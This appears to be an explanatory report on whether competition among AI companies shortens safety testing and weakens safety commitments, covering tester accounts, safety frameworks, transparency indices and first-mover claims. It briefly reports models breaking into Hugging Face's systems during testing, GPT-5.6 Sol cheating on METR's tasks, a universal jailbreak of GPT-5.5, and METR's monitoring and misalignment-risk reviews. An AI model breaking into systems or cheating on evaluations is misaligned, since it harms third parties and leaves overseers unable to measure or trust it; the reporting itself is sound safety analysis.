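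Staged releases also make launch dates misleading. Fable 5 looks rushed in the table because it came only 12 days after Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had given selected organisations a model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, two months earlier. For general release, Anthropic added safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra to a select group of customers first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this kind of head start, which lets defenders use a new model while attackers still have the previous one. The benefit depends on how much better the new model is, so a head start should help less when updates are small.

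A company can also move a launch without changing the tests. It may hold a finished model for weeks until a convenient day, and if the tests are already over, releasing it earlier doesn't reduce testing time. GPT-4o's release date therefore matters less than how much work its testers still had to do.

Frequent updates can help a company correct mistakes. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content that might break OpenAI's rules. But any checks OpenAI ran before release had missed the problem.

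Rapid launches make it harder for outside researchers to keep up. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the models were typically 474 days old when the results appeared. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about seven newer flagships in that time. Slow publishing causes part of this delay, which would matter less if the newer models had the same weaknesses as the old ones.

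Launch dates also don't reflect progress on the stronger models that companies keep in-house. Five days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A company could therefore launch less often while its research sped up. If that research caused an accident before release, no one could have predicted it from the launch dates.

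## What testers, employees and surveyed experts report about safety testing

The people who tested a company's models can say how long the testing lasted, which launch dates don't show. Most of what they have told reporters is about OpenAI. They agree that its testing periods became much shorter after GPT-4, but few of them could know why.

### One week for GPT-4o

The first detailed account appeared in July 2024, in a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three anonymous people familiar with the matter described OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o in spring 2024. They said some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of checks for catastrophic risks, because the company's leaders had already set a May launch date. The company invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. The testers completed the work in a single week.

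OpenAI did not dispute that the checks took a week. A member of the team responsible for them, also anonymous, said the time had been sufficient, though "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. He said nobody wanted to repeat the experience. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and promised more time in future.

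The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass the safety tests. They objected that OpenAI had treated the tests as an afterthought. A company that has already planned its launch party may find it hard to act on a bad result. OpenAI could have launched the fallback version that day instead, which partly addresses the objection.

### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 (*OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, City AM). A person testing o3, which OpenAI released that April, called the haste "a recipe for disaster" (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, Outsource Accelerator).

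Former employees also questioned what OpenAI was testing. The company had committed to testing customised versions of its models to see how dangerous a model could become if someone trained it for a harmful purpose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that it might not be doing this for its most advanced models. Another former employee objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and then released a different version.

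OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, that it tested "near final" versions, and that it still checked thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the cut. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, but did not state how long each expert had access. OpenAI may have spent some of that time working out how to test such a model. Most of the seven months passed before Google had responded to ChatGPT, so the long testing period is consistent with OpenAI having less reason to hurry then.

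### Outside testers in 2026

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, extended the complaint beyond OpenAI. Some testers said they now had far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not report how many testers said this or which companies they meant.

Testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on use, so they can't run large tests even in the days they have. Tests of hacking ability are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a harder version of one test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

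Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, blamed the short testing periods on companies being free to refuse access, which means testers "have to stay on their good side". A company without rivals would have the same power over its testers. Depending on companies for access could also make testers reluctant to complain. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the published account, though METR (2026) reported that this changed none of its conclusions.

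### How much time testers had

For named models, we can check these complaints against what companies and testers published at the time. The blogger miclchen collected the figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. The table adds GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides METR, the testers include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks.

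| Release | Model | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | Outside experts | Not stated |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Outside experts | About 10 weeks, inferred from dates |
| Sept 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About 1 week |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks |
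| Sept 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than 1 week |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR, SecureBio | Not stated |

These figures don't show a steady decline in testing time. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in 2024 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell sharply in February 2026, but the US government's testing centre had a week with Opus 4.6, the same as with Opus 4.5. The large drop came earlier, between GPT-4o and o1-preview, partly because the kind of test changed. Outside experts probed successive versions of GPT-4o over several months, whereas METR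 runs a set of tasks on a nearly finished model.

Only two of the 2026 entries give a number of days, which is too few to confirm what testers told Axios. Many companies never disclose the testing time, and those that do may not be typical.

Nearly all these periods are shorter than the 20 business days given as an appropriate minimum for most serious risks in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR first received a version of GPT-5 20 business days before its release, but spent only three weeks on the evaluation.

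The number of days testers get before release may also matter less than it did. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners and opened it to everyone about two weeks later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government had requested the limited release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests, before any release. Axios reported that during safety testing, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists six evaluations made with companies in 2025 and two in 2026, and proposes studying incidents inside the companies instead of only testing each new model.

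### What testers can do in a week

Work by OpenAI's outside testers gives some support to its point about automation. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had an AI monitor check 385 attempts at its tasks for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and staff confirmed 14 of them by hand, which took much less time than reading all 385 would have. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5 had added an AI review of the model's reasoning and a list of questions for OpenAI to answer, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes seven sets of automated tests, plus questioning by SecureBio's own biologists. Testers can therefore cover more in a week in 2026 than they could in 2023.

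But the same evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max supports the complaint about checkpoints. METR received one version on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the second version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. METR collected nearly all the published results after the warning, so much of the two weeks went into tests it could not use.

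More time would not have solved every testing problem. METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its unedited reasoning and a version without the usual refusals, but the model cheated so often that METR could not measure its ability reliably. METR measures ability by the length of software task a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. Its estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. Opus 4.6 scored too highly on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

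Short tests can also find important flaws. In six hours of expert work, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way past its safeguards on any forbidden request. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute could not properly test the final version.

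Whether testers finished their work and checked the final version is a better measure of testing quality than how many days they had. Apollo Research did not finish testing Opus 4.6. It received its first version 12 days before the launch and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

### Resignations and the number of safety staff

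Several employees left OpenAI with complaints about its priorities. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after GPT-4o launched and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned that February, described safety work being rushed to meet a product's shipping date. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was increasingly marginalising people who worked on AGI safety.

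In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published a letter asking AI companies to free staff from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public. Public complaints may understate the problem if such agreements kept people quiet. But people who resign in protest are not typical of the staff, so their complaints may not reflect what most employees think.

Estimates of safety staffing are rougher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, judged that the people in safety-oriented roles at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. The count depends on which jobs qualify. An engineer who builds monitoring software may not have "safety" in her title, and OpenAI moved Leike's former team into other parts of the company, where its members would be harder for an outsider to count. A single estimate also can't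 show whether competition reduced the number.

### What witnesses know about the cause

Testers know how many days they had to test a model, but usually not why executives chose the launch date. The Post's sources blamed a date set by OpenAI's leaders. The o3 tester blamed demand for the model, which would also give a company without rivals a reason to hurry. Leike blamed products, and Saunders blamed a deadline. None of them named a competitor in these statements. In the Financial Times report, the journalists themselves linked the shorter tests to rivals such as Google, Meta and xAI.

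Employees may not see the whole testing process either. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter, that information about safety procedures was so divided up that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was carrying it out. Kokotajlo said he had no access to what happened behind the scenes when OpenAI's board removed and then reinstated Altman. The employees who signed the 2026 petition blamed competition, but they too may have seen only part of the process.

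The evidence that a rival influenced testing is strongest for GPT-4o, because other sources said that OpenAI wanted to launch it before Google's conference. If both accounts are right, competition set the launch date, which limited the tests. The evidence for other models is mixed. The UK institute had its shortest testing period in the table for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released within minutes of an OpenAI model. But METR had one of its longest testing periods for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after Anthropic's Opus 4.1.

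### What 272 experts expect from competition

The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts about the consequences of racing. In a Delphi study, experts give ratings, read each other's anonymous reasons and can then revise their answers. This one ran for three rounds in late 2025 and covered 24 risks. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

One risk in the study was "competitive dynamics", defined as AI developers or states racing for advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Assuming companies and governments carried on as before, the experts' estimates gave an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated risks. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than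 a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 16.6%.

With practical, cost-effective precautions, that chance fell to about 7%, a larger proportional fall than for AI with dangerous capabilities, where it went from 21.5% to 12%. The experts therefore seem to think policy can reduce the problem of racing. But the study did not specify the precautions, so the experts may have imagined different ones.

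The experts agreed less than the averages suggest. They differed most over how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, across the risks in general. When all of them chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not in the top five. People who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

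The study can't show whether competition makes AI companies less careful, because its definition assumes this. The definition also includes races between states, so the 16.6% is not an estimate of the danger from commercial rivalry alone.

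## What safety policies and outside assessments show

A safety framework is a company's written policy on which safeguards it requires as its models become more dangerous. Companies often explain why they changed their frameworks, so these can reveal more about motives than test schedules do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made parts of their frameworks depend on what competitors do.

### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

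OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level, which means the model makes existing dangers significantly worse. If a model reaches the Critical level, which means it creates a new kind of danger, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified the safeguards the model would need.

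A clause on "marginal risk" lets OpenAI reduce its safeguard requirements if another company develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards would then achieve less, because the danger would already exist. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, barred the release of any model that OpenAI still rated as high-risk after adding safeguards.

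Rivals can also influence OpenAI's ordinary launch decisions, because its internal safety group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major launches, but the three conditions for lowering safeguards don't apply to this judgment.

Some of the framework's looseness is unrelated to competitors. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't state how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also stopped tracking mass persuasion, a change that Goldman and Kahn (2025) highlighted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave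 injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the end of September, it was still working on rules that would require safety documentation before any large training run could continue (OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*).

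### What Anthropic promises alone

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. A footnote added in October 2024 also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

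Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its safety policy separated what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps this division. Anthropic promises unilaterally to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals, but describes them as "not hard commitments".

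Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most from its own commitments on AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that any company with such a model have security strong enough to resist most state hackers. It promises to do ambitious security research, keep full records of its AI development and get an outside review, but it does not promise to reach that level of security itself.

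Three further promises depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
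| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two apply only to models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress. Neither covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which is the most dangerous case in many of the economic models. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to pause.

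Anthropic attributes the revision to a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. The revision therefore shows that expected competition changed Anthropic's promises, but not that it has weakened the safeguards on any model.

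Another reason Anthropic gives, unrelated to rivals, is that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests and controls future models will need. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes at Anthropic, has called the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the revision as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a promise not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

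The policy does create a way to find out when competition affects a decision. If Anthropic believes that AI poses a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by comparing itself with rivals, its risk report must explain how the comparison influenced the decision. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report. Such a report would come close to a written admission that Anthropic accepted a known danger because of its competitors.

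### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind made its commitments conditional before OpenAI did. In its February 2025 framework, it warned that its adoption of the measures described might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Google published the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in April. According to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a documented safety case before any broad release, and Google DeepMind notes that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them widely. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes a higher security standard in the new version but criticises the framework's reliance on the company's own judgment.

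In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it couldn't make the model safe. That promise also depended on competitors, because a model no longer uniquely enables a catastrophe once a rival's model can do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem in some of their thresholds by comparing a model with what was available in a fixed year. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its first framework in April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control.

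xAI set numerical limits in its August 2025 framework. xAI (2025) required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests and to be dishonest less than half the time on a standard test. The numbers make it easy to check whether xAI kept its promise, but the second is a very low bar. The current version, xAI (2026), groups dangers into a model's potential for abuse, its tendencies, such as deceiving users, and abilities with both good and bad uses.

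xAI issued the version in between on 31 December 2025, stating that it complied with a California law that took effect the next day. The law requires large AI developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish any significant change within 30 days with a justification. This is another possible reason for softer promises, since a company has more to lose from a strict commitment that a court can enforce.

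Even the strictest safety frameworks leave out a lot. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8% and 35%.

### Two readings of conditional promises

Conditional promises could permit a race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 90% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 40%. If the other conditions were met, the marginal risk clause would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they blocked just over 40%, and a third company with the same clause could follow. One careless company could then set the standard for everyone. But the clause can't start this process by itself, because if every company had it and followed it, none could be the first to weaken its safeguards.

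The opposite reading is that an unconditional promise handicaps only the company that keeps it and may leave the public no safer. A company would also mislead people by making a promise it expected to break under pressure.

This defence of matching a rival's lower standard is much weaker for loss of control than for misuse. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model, stricter safeguards at OpenAI may prevent little harm, much as in Polborn's model, where the least careful product determines the outcome. But if the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, each careless company adds to the risk. If two companies each had an independent 5% chance of such a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10%.

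OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies differ when the companies don't know how careful their rivals are. OpenAI cannot lower its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival is careless. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful, so without that evidence it is free to continue. This difference matters in practice because companies rarely know much about each other's unreleased models.

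A company's promise to be careful if its rivals are can still help. In a stag hunt, Anthropic's second promise could give a rival some of the confidence it needs to test fully. But the promise would no longer apply if even one competitor refused to show its safeguards, so it would work better alongside inspections of every company.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute collects public documents and sends the companies a survey. Independent experts then grade each area, and the institute converts the grades into a score on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.

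| | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | – | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | F | 0.33 |

Five companies' grades rose or fell between the last two editions, but letter grades can exaggerate the size of a change. OpenAI, for example, missed a C+ by 0.02 points. Over the whole period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all improved despite intense competition between them.

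The reviewers found that the same four companies had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development, Axios reported. The companies could still earn better grades because the index covers much more than those commitments. In existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling far more capable AI, no company did better than a D+.

The institute has also changed its indicators, which numbered 42 in the first edition and 37 in the latest. Companies can raise their grades by answering the survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five answered it for the first time in the December 2025 edition. A higher grade may therefore mean that reviewers knew more about a company, rather than that its models had become safer.

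### The fall in transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, checks whether companies disclose 100 facts about their models, such as what data they were trained on and how people use them, and gives a point for each one disclosed. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

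| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

Much of the fall in the average comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. In 2025 they added xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Midjourney, which averaged about 22 points. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55 to 49, or about 6 points, compared with 18 for all the companies scored.

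Even that smaller fall may not mean that companies disclosed less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced some indicators and made others stricter. If a company met 50 indicators one year and failed the stricter versions of ten of them the next, its score would drop to 40 even if it published exactly the same information. Scoring the 2024 disclosures by the 2025 rules would show how much of the fall came from companies disclosing less.

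The researchers also changed how they gathered information. In 2024, every company submitted its own report. In 2025, seven did, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025)). Meta and OpenAI submitted reports in both years, so this change can't explain the large drops in their scores, though the stricter questions might explain part of them.

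Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company values transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. IBM scored 95 in 2025 despite having competitors. But IBM does not compete to build the most capable model, so its score does not rule out that this race makes companies more secretive. All four frontier companies with scores in both years became less transparent on this measure.

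### Late and missing system cards

A simpler test is whether a company publishes a system card with each model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI made 14 main launches in 2025, and three of those launches had no card on the day. Google published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks late, explaining that the first release was experimental. xAI took six weeks to publish one for Grok 4 and never published one for Grok 3.

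All nine launches by OpenAI and Anthropic had a card or an update to an earlier one. Companies trying to catch up may be more likely to skip this documentation, but three cases from two companies are too few to establish that. OpenAI had also been late before, publishing the system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after the launch that its testers described as rushed.

The count leaves out models that a company doesn't consider frontier models. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. The next day, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings with each frontier release. Since January 2026, the California law has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so later improvement could reflect the law rather than a change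 in competition.

Cards have also become much longer. Anthropic's grew from 42 pages for Claude 3 in March 2024 to about 120 for Claude 4 in May 2025. Length is a poor measure of quality, but longer cards have given outsiders more to check.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside reviewers can examine evidence that companies don't publish. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about risk, starting with a pilot report in October 2025. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's report on AI automating research did not adequately support the company's view that the risk was very low (METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). METR then reviewed changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

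In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from very low to low, while noting that the evidence could still support the lower rating. METR published its review of this part of the report in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

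METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. Anyone who read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. But METR's access shows that a company can let critics see unflattering evidence while competing hard.

Other companies have begun to accept similar scrutiny. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risks from AI agents working inside their companies (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include giving the company time to fix problems before the findings come out (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). That delay can protect users from a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it also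 gives OpenAI some control over when unfavorable findings become public.

### Can these measures show the effect of competition?

Some safeguards became stronger while competition intensified. Anthropic introduced tighter protections against biological and chemical weapons with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous requests. OpenAI added comparable biological safeguards to its ChatGPT agent two months later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring of models in training and tests used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work required. These measures are expensive, so competition has not stopped companies from spending more on safety, though they might have spent even more, or started sooner, without rivals.

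More capable models also need stronger safeguards, so a company could improve its safeguards every year and still have weaker ones than its models require. Neither index measures that gap. They record what companies do and disclose, and a company can earn the same grade for a safeguard regardless of how capable its model is.

Comparing companies doesn't isolate the effect of competition on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI are close rivals and have the two highest safety grades, while Mistral and DeepSeek have the lowest. We would expect the opposite if close competition were the main influence on these grades. But the leaders also have more money, larger safety teams, and more attention from governments and the press, so they might score even higher if they were not racing each other.

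The frameworks give more direct evidence, because Anthropic names competition as a reason for changing its promises. But a company may prefer to blame its rivals for a change it also wanted for other reasons, such as lower legal risk. A better test would be whether Anthropic delayed a highly capable model when it had a clear lead, since its policy would then require the delay and it would lose its main excuse for not waiting.

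## What companies say about being first and about their competitors

AI companies give two main reasons for hurrying. One is that whoever builds AGI first will gain a decisive lead. The other is that if a careful company holds back, a less careful one will build AGI anyway. Both reasons predate most of the companies and appear in the emails that led to the founding of OpenAI.

### What founders and executives have said about winning

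In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". This email and many others became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

OpenAI's founders wrote more about political power than about lost sales. Musk complained in 2016 that Google's laboratory DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal was partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the control Musk was demanding could let him create one. Musk gave a similar account of OpenAI's origins in court in 2026, testifying that it existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life (Fortune (2026)).

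Executives have since talked more about markets. In a 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Brin told Google's AI staff in a February 2025 memo that the final race to AGI was under way. Later that year, Zuckerberg said it would be unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that being late to superintelligence was the bigger risk. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also reflected the belief that AGI would be exceptionally valuable. For years, it included a clause under which Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) tracked the clause until it appeared to end in April 2026.

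These statements combine three claims about the leading company: it might lock in its customers, use its AI to improve faster than its rivals, or gain military or political power over everyone else. A company could be right about one and wrong about the others.

### Whether early companies keep their customers

More users give a company more conversations to learn from, but this advantage does not seem to be decisive. ChatGPT has had a large lead in users since 2022, yet Anthropic passed OpenAI in business spending by Menlo Ventures' count, and in May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026)). Conversations with consumers may still help a company in ways that matter less to businesses.

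Switching costs are harder to judge. A company that connects its software to one model can usually connect it to another, but it has to test everything again. Menlo Ventures found in 2025 that only 11% of the businesses it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Yet market shares changed quickly, probably because much of the spending was new. When the market is growing fast, a supplier can keep most of its customers and still lose its lead.

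Anthropic's lead looks no more secure. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz considered this weak for Anthropic and attributed it partly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. Customers can also switch to open-weight models, which they can run themselves, often at lower cost. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) lists preventing that switch among the reasons companies feel pressure to improve.

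Research on older industries gives little support to the idea that pioneers usually keep their markets. Early studies found that pioneers had much larger market shares than later entrants, but they relied on data from surviving businesses. In 1993, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used historical records covering about 500 brands in 50 product categories, including brands that had failed. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that pioneers' average market share was 10%. The companies that led early in a market's growth did much better, although they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. In 2005, Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued that being first is least likely to give a company an advantage when technology changes quickly, as it does in AI.

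ChatGPT's hold on consumers is the best evidence for lock-in. People get used to a product, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations is more useful than a new one. But a lead built on consumer habits is a much smaller advantage than the permanent lead that Anthropic described to investors in 2023.

### Whether a lead in AI research grows

If AI builds better AI, a company that is slightly ahead might use its model to get further ahead. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models. He thought AI might be able to build its successor on its own within one to two years.

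Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software, and that its engineers produced about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, according to SmarterX. Producing eight times as much code does not make research eight times faster. If writing code took up 30% of a project and AI made it eight times faster, the whole project would still take 74% as long, because the experiments and decisions would take the same time. The volume of code also doesn't show how much of it was useful.

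The faster AI capability grows, the more a lead of a given length matters. Suppose one company follows the same path as another, seven weeks behind. That is about how long the median lead on Epoch AI's capability score has lasted. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 10% more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is three times as capable, and if it doubles every two weeks, 11 times. A seven-week lead could therefore become decisive during very rapid AI self-improvement, even though similar leads have meant little so far.

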